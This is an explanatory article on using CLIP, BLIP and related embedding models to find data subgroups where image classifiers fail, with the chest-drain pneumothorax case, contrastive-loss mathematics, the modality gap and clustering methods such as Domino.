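# Finding Data Subgroups with CLIP and BLIP to Debug Models

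## What is a data subgroup, and why look for one without labels?

An image classifier can be right about most of its inputs and still fail regularly on one particular kind. If nobody has labelled that kind of input, the failures are hard to see in the classifier's average accuracy. Researchers have therefore built methods that search a dataset for such subgroups, or "slices", automatically. This is called slice discovery. Many of these methods rely on models that relate images to language, chiefly CLIP, which matches images with captions. BLIP, which can write captions and answer questions about images, has a secondary role.

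### The chest-drain case

The standard example comes from radiology. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a well-known type of classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by hand, marking whether each had a drain, so that the team could score the two groups separately.

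They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. To a large extent, the classifier had learned to recognise the treatment. This made it worse at detecting the cases a hospital most needs to find, because patients with a drain are already under care and an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

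Other groups have found the same weakness. At a Munich hospital, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, tested several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays. One reached an AUC of 0.767 on collapsed lungs with drains and 0.601, not far above guessing, on those without. A later version, trained on images in which people had outlined the collapse itself, narrowed the gap to 0.892 against 0.831. Newer architectures have not removed the problem. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-type models as classifiers, and five did better on images with drains. The size of the effect varies, though. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the internal features of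 one of those six and found a smaller gap, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets that affect how a model trains and performs. The dataset's single "pneumothorax" label covered two visually and clinically different groups of patients.

### How an average hides a subgroup

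Suppose a test set includes 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 with a drain and 200 without. A classifier detects the collapsed lung in 95% of the patients with a drain (760) and half of those without (100). Its overall detection rate is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%, and you couldn't tell from that figure that it misses half the patients without a drain, who make up a fifth of the total. Smaller subgroups are even harder to notice because they have less effect on the overall score. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the data, getting every member wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most two percentage points.

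Real cases can be this lopsided. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a group of 738 skin-lesion images on which a cancer classifier was right only 5% of the time. The test set had 68,496 images, so these errors lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues built an example deliberately in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*. They trained a necktie detector on celebrity photographs selected so that neckties and eyeglasses tended to occur together. The detector correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only 51.9% of the people without neckties who wore glasses.

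### Subgroup, error slice, coherence

A subgroup, or slice, is a set of data examples that share some characteristic: X-rays without a drain, photographs of vintage cars. An error slice is a subgroup on which the model under investigation (the debugged model, from here on) does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. "Clearly" needs a number, and the literature supplies it in two slightly different ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, give the usual condition as

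mean error in the subgroup − mean error over all the data > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, compare the subgroup with everything outside it:

mean performance inside < mean performance outside − ε.

They leave the choice of ε to the application and used ten points of accuracy in their own tests. The two conditions are nearly equivalent for small subgroups. If the subgroup makes up a share p of the data, its gap to the whole is (1 − p) times its gap to the rest. In the invented example above, the classifier's accuracy on the subgroup is 45 points lower than on the patients with drains and 36 points (0.8 × 45) lower than on all patients.

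Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold τ is hard to choose and that a high error rate need not indicate a systematic failure. Small groups can have high error rates by chance. If a model is right 90% of the time on every kind of input, about 7% of random groups of ten images will still show an accuracy of 70% or less. A program that examines dozens of small groups and reports the worst will therefore nearly always find one with low accuracy, even if the model has no systematic failure.

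This is one reason why researchers look for a second property, coherence, which is the degree to which the members of a subgroup share one concept that a person can recognise. Eyuboglu and colleagues require both that the model do worse on the subgroup and that a person be able to say what unites it. The set of all the model's mistakes meets the first requirement, since its accuracy is zero, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix. "Photographs taken outdoors" is a coherent subgroup, but it is of no interest if the model handles those photographs well.

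Coherence is the harder of the two to measure because it depends on human judgement, so some methods substitute a computable quantity. For example, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) scores a group partly by how tightly its members cluster around their centre. However, a tight cluster may not have a theme that a person would recognise.

### Why the ordinary tools miss it

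The standard ways to break down a model's average performance all require the relevant attribute to be recorded. A confusion matrix counts how often the model predicted each class for each true class. For a pneumothorax detector, the cell for missed cases combines patients with and without chest drains. Per-class accuracy also combines them, since "pneumothorax" is one class. Filtering by metadata (the patient's age or sex, the make of the scanner) can divide the data further, but only by attributes in the existing columns. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that slicing by category depends entirely on tabular data.

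Neither ChestX-ray14 nor CheXpert, another large public collection, came with drain labels, so researchers who need them have had to make their own. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training a separate drain detector for CheXpert and discarding every image on which it was unsure. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a similar detector for ChestX-ray14. These labels can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five ChestX-ray14 images with automatic drain labels and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". Estimates of the share of collapsed lungs with a drain also differ. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted 80% in their test set, whereas the labels that Pedersen and colleagues used give about 63% for theirs. Enough separate studies have found the gap in performance to make it believable, but its exact size on any one dataset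 depends on who labelled the drains.

More metadata does not necessarily help. Bissoto and colleagues had 20 recorded attributes for their chest X-rays, including demographics, other illnesses and some image artefacts. Splitting the images by these attributes revealed no group with very poor results. Grouping the same images automatically repeatedly produced subgroups with accuracy under 60%, while accuracy on most subgroups was near 90%. There may be even less metadata once a model is deployed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that hospitals often run imaging models without the demographic, device and quality records that an audit requires.

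Metadata can also point to the wrong cause. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women, and anatomy was a plausible explanation. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a slice discovery method and found that chest drains were unevenly distributed between the best and worst groups. In CheXpert, drains were also more common among men than women in patients without a pneumothorax. When the team gave both sexes the same proportion of drains in the test set, the difference in performance was no longer significant. A developer who had only compared results by sex would have found a real gap, but might have corrected for the wrong attribute.

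### Searching by hand

In practice, developers analyze errors by looking at images. *VibE* (2025), a paper about a visual tool for error analysis, includes interviews with seven machine learning engineers at a tech company who worked with images daily and had between 4 and 11 years of experience. The engineers discussed the steps of error analysis, the tools they used, and examples of errors and their causes. By analyzing the errors, they formed plausible ideas of what had gone wrong.

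Seven people are a small sample, and what they reported may reflect the habits of one workplace. But an earlier paper describes much the same routine. According to Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, developers often sift through thousands of failures, many of them random one-offs. They also have few tools for finding further images of the same kind, which makes it hard to gather more evidence for a hypothesis. (A hypothesis, in this setting, is a statement in words of a kind of input on which the debugged model is believed to underperform.)

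Further evidence matters because looking only at the failures can mislead. If eight of ten misclassified photographs are dark, darkness may seem to be the cause, but the model may also have classified many dark photographs correctly. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that manual inspection is slow and open to confirmation bias. Their introduction to Domino lets readers try it on the 155 images, out of 50,000, that a standard classifier got wrong when detecting cars. The pattern is hard to see by scrolling, partly because several of the apparent errors are cars that were mislabelled in the dataset.

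Labelling everything in advance is the thorough alternative, but it takes a lot of work. To build a test collection of known error slices for object detection and segmentation, Zhang and colleagues had experts define 42 hypotheses, and annotators then spent 1,500 person-hours matching images to them. This approach also finds only the slices that the experts thought of.

### What the automatic search needs

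Grouping images by content works poorly on raw pixels, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. The search for subgroups therefore begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar embeddings. We can think of each image as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with as many dimensions as the embedding has numbers.

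To compare two embeddings a and b, most methods in this area use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) this gives 24/25, or 0.96, so the arrows point almost the same way. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it gives 0, so the arrows are at right angles. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the arrows' directions.

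Clustering then sorts the points into groups whose members lie close together, without using labels. One of the simplest algorithms, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it on their pneumothorax cases, using features from inside the classifier itself. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the images had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. This split was close to the one a radiologist had found by examining the failures. On a collection of bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the images with metal hardware from the rest; they made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

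The images should be held-out data, meaning images that the debugged model did not see in training. A model may have all but memorised its training images, so its errors there are few and unrepresentative. It is also wise to split the held-out data, because random groups of ten can look bad by chance, so a group chosen for the model's poor performance on one set of images will tend to look worse than it is. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their groups on one held-out set and measured performance on another.

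The method has four steps. The developer embeds the held-out images, groups the embeddings and looks for groups with many errors, describes what the images in such a group have in common, and checks the description against further evidence. Olesen and colleagues followed these steps in a second task, detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. After looking over the best and worst groups, they suspected that heart monitor cables explained the difference in performance. They then labelled 100 random images from each group. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the sample from the worst group and 10% of the sample from the best. This confirmed the description but didn't establish whether the cables caused the errors. Testing that would take a comparison like the one they had made for drains, with cables equally common in both groups.

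## How do CLIP and BLIP place images and words in one space?

An ordinary image encoder has no connection to language, so a person has to look at a group of images to work out what they share. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) embeds images and texts in the same space, so a program can compute the cosine similarity between a photograph and a sentence. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and released it in 2021 (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

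### From a batch of captions to a table of cosines

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a matrix multiplication that converts the network's output into a vector, and both encoders' vectors have the same number of entries, say 512. CLIP then rescales every vector to length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

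Contrastive training uses batches of image-caption pairs. For a batch of N pairs, the encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and the program computes the cosine between every image vector and every text vector. These cosines form an N × N table, with the N real pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N mismatches elsewhere. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the cosines on the diagonal relative to the rest. The mismatches require no extra data collection, because every caption in the batch serves as a wrong answer for all the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gave each image 32,767 wrong captions.

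CLIP's developers first trained a model to write each image's caption word for word. It learned slowly because people can describe the same picture in many ways. A model that only predicted which words the caption contained, in any order, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) three times as fast. A model that matched whole captions to images learned four times as fast as that.

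### The contrastive loss

Let s_ij be the cosine between image i and text j. For each image, CLIP turns its row of the table into probabilities:

p(text j | image i) = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ).

The number τ is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between cosines. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer. CLIP computes it along the rows (choosing a text for each image) and down the columns (choosing an image for each text), and takes the mean of the two:

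L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ) + log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji / τ) ) ].

CLIP learns the temperature during training. It started at 0.07, and Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01 to prevent training from becoming unstable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that it ended at 0.01.

Suppose a batch contains two pairs, a dog with its caption and a car with its caption. Each image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 30 and 20, so the correct caption gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of the wrong one. Its probability is 99.995% and the loss is about 0.00005. If the two cosines were swapped, the loss would be about 10. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the correct caption would get a probability of 81%, and at a temperature of 1 it would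 get 52%.

So a difference of 0.10 in cosine can decide a match almost completely, and an excellent match can have a cosine of only 0.30. Because this loss depends only on differences between cosines, adding 0.40 to every cosine in the batch would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The cosine between an image and a text therefore can't be read as a percentage or compared directly with the cosine between two images.

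### How captions supply meaning, and what they leave out

CLIP learns from images paired with captions, without a list of classes. Suppose two strangers post photographs of vintage cars, one captioned "1957 Chevrolet at a car show" and the other "my grandfather's old Chevy". Across millions of pairs, captions like these accompany similar pictures, so the text encoder learns to give them similar vectors. Training pulls each photograph's vector towards its caption's vector, which brings the two photographs' vectors near each other. The loss never compares two images directly, and researchers disagree about how well the distances between image vectors reflect how similar the images are. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, consider these distances unreliable, while Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reject that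 view.

The same mechanism lets CLIP classify images without further training. A developer embeds a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns an image to the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to it. On ImageNet, CLIP matched the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

But a caption mentions only part of a picture, and the image encoder receives only the picture, so its output can't depend on what the caption mentions. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) argue that the encoder can best reduce the loss by giving most weight to whatever captions usually mention, which tends to be one or two prominent objects. They tested this by training five models on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other respects.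 For each model, every caption mentioned one chosen factor, which differed between models, and the other factors appeared only by chance. In each model, the chosen factor had the most influence on similarity.

The effect depends on how likely a caption is to mention a thing when it is in the picture. Captions usually mention a dog in a photograph but not the colour of the wall behind it. Overall word frequency doesn't explain the effect. Words for attributes are more common than words for objects in LAION-2B, a large collection of web images with captions, yet most of the 98 models that Schrodi and colleagues examined favoured objects.

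A feature must also help to tell one pair from another. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) describes experiments where each training image and its caption shared an artificial identifying mark. One model relied so heavily on the marks that its performance fell to zero, even though the images and captions still shared plenty of ordinary content. The paper concludes that a contrastive loss mainly teaches the easiest shared features that are enough to match the pairs. Which features are enough depends on the other pairs in the batch. Among random web images, "dog" may be enough to pick out the right caption, and the breed matters only if there are other dogs. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on models that match sounds with texts, argues that the composition of the batch determines which attribute a model learns at all.

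For debugging, this means that an error slice can be invisible in the embeddings. If a classifier fails on photographs with a certain kind of compression damage, and captions never mention such damage, the affected images may be scattered across the space. This is a tendency and not a strict rule. An encoder may retain details that the loss gives it no reason to represent, but a developer can't count on it. (Captions also seldom mention what is absent, which may contribute to the trouble that CLIP has with negation, as it also does with counting.)

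### Encoders for X-rays and brain recordings

X-rays are rare among web images, so the words "chest X-ray" are nearly always enough to distinguish an X-ray from the other images in its batch. Training on web images therefore does little to make the encoder represent the state of the lung. In hospital data, the captions are radiologists' reports and every image in the batch is an X-ray, so the encoder has to use the findings to tell the images apart.

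Radford and colleagues describe CLIP as a simplified form of ConVIRT, an earlier method that a different team developed in 2020 for medical images and their reports. ConVIRT picked one sentence at random from the text that came with an image, whereas CLIP uses the whole text. The larger difference was scale, since ConVIRT had trained on far fewer images, one to two hundred thousand at most. MIMIC-CLIP applies CLIP's training method to MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports. EEG-CLIP replaces the image encoder with one for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and matches the recordings with doctors' written descriptions. Eyuboglu and colleagues used encoders of this kind to apply Domino to medical data.

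Such an encoder still depends on what radiologists wrote in their reports. They routinely comment on the position of tubes, so the encoder is likely to represent a chest drain. It is less likely to represent the heart monitor cables that Olesen and colleagues suspected in their atelectasis task if the reports don't mention them.

### BLIP: one vector for the image, one for the pair, and a caption

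Salesforce Research released BLIP (Bootstrapping Language-Image Pre-training) a year after CLIP. *BLIP* (Li, Li et al., 2022) trains a single model on three objectives at once.

*Image-text contrast* works much as it does in CLIP. An image encoder and a text encoder each produce a vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs together. BLIP adds a slowly changing copy of the encoders that supplies softer targets, because a caption from another pair in the batch may also fit the image. A developer can cluster these image vectors as they would CLIP's.

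In *image-text matching*, BLIP learns to predict whether a text belongs to an image. To make the task harder, it trains more often on mismatched pairs that score as similar under the contrastive objective. BLIP adds layers to the text encoder that let each word use information from different parts of the image, and the output is one vector for the image and text together. This vector changes whenever the text changes, so it is useful for checking a description but does not represent the image alone. Clustering such vectors would group combinations of images and texts.

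*Caption generation* trains a decoder, a network that writes a sentence about the image one word at a time. It predicts each word from the image and the words so far.

Debugging tools mostly use BLIP to write descriptions from scratch. CLIP can only score texts that somebody supplies, so it can't find the right description of a subgroup if that description isn't on the list. With some further training, BLIP can also answer questions about each image, such as whether it shows a person or what the weather is like, and a tool can record the answers as new metadata.

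BLIP needed a good captioner to improve its own training data, since web captions often don't describe the picture. In one example, a photo of birds over a lake at sunset came with the web text "from bridge near my house". One early version of the model wrote new captions, another discarded texts that didn't match their images, and a new model was then trained on the result. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs captioned by people, the share of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first rose from 78.4% to 80.6%.

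The captioner's method of choosing words also affected the results. Searching for the most probable caption tends to produce phrases that are common in the training data. Choosing words partly at random gave more varied captions, and although the filter rejected more of them (25% instead of 19%), the model trained on them did better. There is a similar tradeoff in debugging, where a common phrase may leave out the unusual detail that explains an error, and a more varied caption may mention something that isn't in the image.

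BLIP's successor, BLIP-2, makes it easier to use a stronger language model. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a small "querying transformer" connects an existing image encoder to an existing large language model. Both stay frozen, meaning training doesn't change them. In the original BLIP, the visual and language parts are so closely coupled that moving to a new language model typically takes substantial retraining, according to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026). Later multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can do the same captioning and question answering. A tool that groups images by CLIP embeddings and describes them with one of these models relies on two models, each with its own errors.

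### The modality gap

Although CLIP's images and texts share a space, they don't mix in it. The image vectors lie in one region and the text vectors in another, and this separation is the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measure it as the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector:

gap = ‖ (1/n) Σ_i x_i − (1/n) Σ_i y_i ‖.

For 5,000 photographs and captions from COCO, CLIP's gap was 0.82. Because all the vectors have length 1, the average cosine between two items of the same type (averaging images and texts) was higher than the average cosine between an image and a text by half the square of the gap, or 0.34. That is more than three times the difference that decided the two-pair example. A clustering algorithm given both images and captions would probably separate pictures from words before it separated dogs from cars.

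Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap to the encoders' starting state. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the cone differs from one network to another. The starting state can't explain the whole gap, though, because when they trained a model whose images and texts started almost together, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. With the usual start, it grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the difference between the modalities by giving two encoders identical starting weights and training them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. A gap of 0.75 still appeared at a temperature of 0.01, but it was only 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09.

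Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings mainly to the captions. In their experiments with digits, the gap closed when the captions mentioned every attribute of the image, even if it started large, and grew as the captions left attributes out. Cutting real web captions to a half or a quarter of their length also widened it.

These explanations are compatible. If captions leave things out, some wrong captions will score higher than the right one. A low temperature makes the loss from such mistakes large. In a two-pair batch with a temperature of 0.01, a wrong caption that scores 0.05 higher than the right one gives a loss of about 5. If the encoder moves all the captions closer together, so that the lead shrinks to 0.01, the loss falls to about 1.3, though the ranking is still wrong. Mager and colleagues show mathematically that this pressure favours a tight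 cluster of texts at some distance from the image.

Closing the gap doesn't necessarily improve the model. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the ordinary loss, which left a gap of 0.88. Raising the temperature to 0.70 during training cut the gap to 0.02, but the share of images whose correct caption ranked first fell from 76% to 50%. It worked better to add other images to the wrong answers for each image, and other texts to the wrong answers for each text, so that moving all the texts away from the images no longer lowered the loss. This cut the gap to between 0.05 and 0.12 and left the retrieval score almost unchanged.

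Developers who use a finished model can only correct its embeddings afterwards. The gap between image and text embeddings is mostly a shift in one direction. Sharma and Saxena (2026) found in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* that a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text means in the CLIP and SigLIP encoders they examined. However, texts differ in their position along that direction, so shifting the images changes the scores of some texts more than others. When Sharma and Saxena subtracted the images' average position along it, 27% of the predicted classes changed and accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting the full mean from images and texts separately, then rescaling the vectors to length 1, raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. The choice of correction can therefore change which word ranks first in a tool that names subgroups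 by comparing images with words.

### Encoders in use in 2026

Among models with two separate encoders, a common choice is SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, released in four sizes. Like its predecessor SigLIP, it replaces CLIP's competition between captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every cell of the table:

L = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j log( 1 + exp( −z_ij (a·s_ij + b) ) ),

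where z_ij is +1 for a real pair and −1 for a mismatch, and the model learns the scale a and the offset b. An image no longer needs its caption to beat all the others in the batch, which makes training less dependent on batch size. The offset can absorb a constant shift in the cosines, so this loss doesn't force images and texts together either. Herzog and Wang found almost the same separation between them in SigLIP and SigLIP 2.

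The new version also trains on tasks besides matching images with texts. A decoder learns to write captions and to connect phrases with regions of the image, and Tschannen and colleagues discard it after training. In the last fifth of training, the image encoder also learns to match its features for a small part of an image to those for the whole, and to predict the features of hidden patches. These two tasks need no text, so they can train the encoder to represent details that captions omit. The training data also grew to 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages.

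Among versions of similar size, CLIP classifies 68.3% of ImageNet images correctly without further training, compared with 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also ranks SigLIP 2 first among image encoders for multimodal language models. With the same language model and image resolution, one SigLIP 2 version averaged 53.1 and OpenAI's CLIP averaged 49.8. These tests measure recognition and question answering, so the best encoder for them may not be the best for finding errors.

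The newest embedding models no longer use two separate encoders. Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues presented Google's Gemini Embedding 2 in May 2026, in *Gemini Embedding 2*. It starts from the Gemini language model, which already handles images, sound and video, and contrastive training adapts it to produce embeddings. Because a single network processes every type of input, it can also embed an image and a text together as one item. Alibaba's model, described in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), and Tencent's, described by Zhou, Mei and colleagues in *WeMM-Embedding* (2026), also place several types of input in one space. Developers can still use such models on images alone, as *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) does with Cohere Embed v4.

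A smaller open model followed in October. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) first trained it to reproduce the embeddings of Gemini Embedding 2 and then switched to a contrastive loss. For text and images it needs 439 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), few enough to run on a phone. Its loss also compares queries with other queries and targets with other targets, to keep the two groups from settling in separate regions. Mager and colleagues tested a similar remedy on CLIP. The model can also take a short text prefix that states the task. The prefix affects the embedding, so a developer who wants to cluster images should use the same prefix for all of them.

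## How are embeddings grouped into subgroups?

The simplest method is to run a standard clustering algorithm on the embeddings and check how well the debugged model does on each cluster. *VibE*, the visual tool for error analysis, uses CLIP to embed each held-out image as a vector of 512 numbers, then groups the vectors with k-means or DBSCAN. It ranks the clusters by the debugged model's average score so that a developer can start with the worst.

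One engineer used VibE on an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture. The engineer divided 4,905 everyday photographs into 50 clusters with k-means and ranked the clusters by how well the detector's boxes matched those of human annotators. The worst cluster had 109 photographs, mostly of fruit in markets and streets. The annotators sometimes boxed each banana and sometimes the whole pile, and the detector's boxes varied in the same way.

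K-means puts every image in a cluster, even an image that resembles nothing else in the dataset. DBSCAN joins images that have enough close neighbours and leaves isolated images out. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, but the developer has to decide how close a neighbour must be and how many are enough. Both algorithms normally use straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the two measures rank neighbours identically, because

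‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

Clustering a whole dataset at once may mostly recover the classes. In a dataset of cats and trucks, the embeddings probably differ most between the two classes, a distinction the labels already record. GEORGE, an early slice discovery method that Konforti and colleagues describe, therefore clusters each class separately. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) instead subtracts from each embedding the average embedding of its class, to shift the emphasis from the main object to its surroundings. This centers every class on the same point, so trucks in snow and cats in snow can fall into one cluster if CLIP represents snow similarly in both. Distances between images of the same class stay the same, because those images all move by the same amount.

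The developer also has to choose what to embed. If a detector misses one of twenty objects in a street photograph, an embedding of the whole photograph may contain little information about that object. Zhang and colleagues note in their work on GH-ESD that some recent methods for detectors cluster embeddings of single objects instead. In a VibE session on a model that generates views of 3D objects, each item was the average of 56 embeddings, one for each camera angle.

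### How many clusters, and which come first

VibE lets the user set the number of clusters. Its test users chose 20 clusters for 1,030 scanned household objects (about 50 images per cluster) and 50 clusters for 19,867 faces (about 400 per cluster). With too few clusters, a cluster's average can hide a small subgroup, just as the overall average can. Too many clusters may split the subgroup into pieces so small that chance has a large effect on their error rates.

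The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) offers an automatic choice for clustering methods that fit a probability distribution to the data:

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L,

where n is the number of images, m is the number of parameters in the fitted model and L is the probability it assigns to the data. The developer fits the model with different numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the lowest BIC. In three dimensions, a cluster with a freely shaped normal distribution adds ten parameters. With 1,000 images, another cluster is therefore worth adding only if it raises ln L by more than about 35. Both Olesen and colleagues and Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, use this criterion. But it rewards a good description of how the points are distributed, and the best description need not separate the debugged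 model's failures from its successes.

Other methods make more clusters than they need and keep the worst. Domino fits 25 clusters to the whole dataset, and *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) fits 36 to each class. The extra clusters make it less likely that a subgroup stays hidden, but the same subgroup can appear in several of them. In one FACTS example, three of the six worst clusters of blond celebrities were mostly men.

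Ranking clusters by average score favours small ones, because their averages vary most by chance. Plumb and colleagues instead multiply a cluster's error rate by its number of errors. A cluster of 10 images with 5 errors then scores 2.5, while a cluster of 200 with 40 errors scores 8 and ranks higher despite its lower error rate. Olesen and colleagues use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of disease and the truth (1 or 0). They repeatedly resample each cluster to see how much its score varies, then choose as the worst cluster the one whose score is still bad near the favourable end of its range. This makes a small cluster with an uncertain score less likely to be chosen.

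### All 512 dimensions, or two?

Developers can compress the embeddings before clustering them. UMAP, a popular tool for this, finds each image's nearest neighbours in the original space and then arranges the images on a plane so that neighbours stay close together. VibE uses UMAP to draw a map of the dataset, with each image shown as a point coloured by the debugged model's score. Users can cluster either the original vectors or the points on the map.

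Clustering the full vectors keeps all the information in the embedding, but it takes more computation and the results are harder to inspect. With many dimensions, the distances between points also tend to become alike (the "curse of dimensionality"), so near and far neighbours are harder to tell apart. Two-dimensional clustering is faster, and a person can see on the map why the algorithm drew a boundary where it did. Plumb and colleagues argue that clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions and were surprised that few slice discovery methods had used this approach.

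A flat map of CLIP embeddings must distort some distances, because 513 points can all be equally far from one another in 512 dimensions, but at most three can on a plane. UMAP gives priority to close neighbours. A gap between two groups on the map may not reflect their distance in the original space, and two kinds of image that CLIP separates may overlap. One of VibE's test users knew about these distortions but still found the map useful for seeing how the samples were distributed. To keep the distortions from affecting the groups, a developer can cluster the full vectors and use the map only to view the result.

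Some methods reduce embeddings to an intermediate size. When an embedding has more than 256 dimensions, Domino first reduces it to 128 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. This mainly saves time, but it may lose a subgroup that differs from the other images only in a direction with little overall variation. Olesen and colleagues cluster the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's. They insert a layer with 128 outputs just before the classifier's final decision and train only that layer. This is meant to keep the information that matters to the classifier's predictions, whereas UMAP and principal component analysis don't use those predictions.

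### Why plain clusters mix successes and failures

K-means groups images using only their embeddings, not whether the debugged model got them right, so its clusters won't necessarily separate failures from successes. Suppose a car detector fails when there is rain on the lens. If CLIP represents the street more strongly than the raindrops, the rainy photographs will be spread among ordinary street scenes. If 30 of the 200 images in a cluster are rainy, and the detector fails on only those 30, the developer will see a cluster of street scenes with 85% accuracy.

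Plain clusters also mix different kinds of error. A cluster of car park images might contain both missed cars and false alarms, which could have different causes.

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that appending the debugged model's loss on each image to the embedding before clustering often fails, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the single number for the loss. Even when it works, the usual loss doesn't distinguish a false positive from a false negative.

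The PlaneSpot method of Plumb and colleagues works on one class at a time. It reduces the classifier's own features to two coordinates and adds a similar number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class, as a third. A weight sets how much the confidence counts. Because the confidence is one of only three coordinates, it can affect the clusters much more than it could as one of 513.

### Domino's error-aware mixture model

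Domino includes the model's errors in the clustering itself. It assumes that each held-out image belongs to one slice j, with probability P(j). Within a slice, the embedding z follows a normal distribution around the slice's centre, with a separate spread in each dimension. Each slice also has its own probabilities for the true label y and for the debugged model's prediction ŷ. Domino treats the embedding, label and prediction as independent of one another once the slice is known.

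This gives the log-likelihood

ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ.

The inner sum runs over the slices and the outer one over the images. The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. At γ = 0 they have no effect, and Domino becomes an ordinary mixture of normal distributions.

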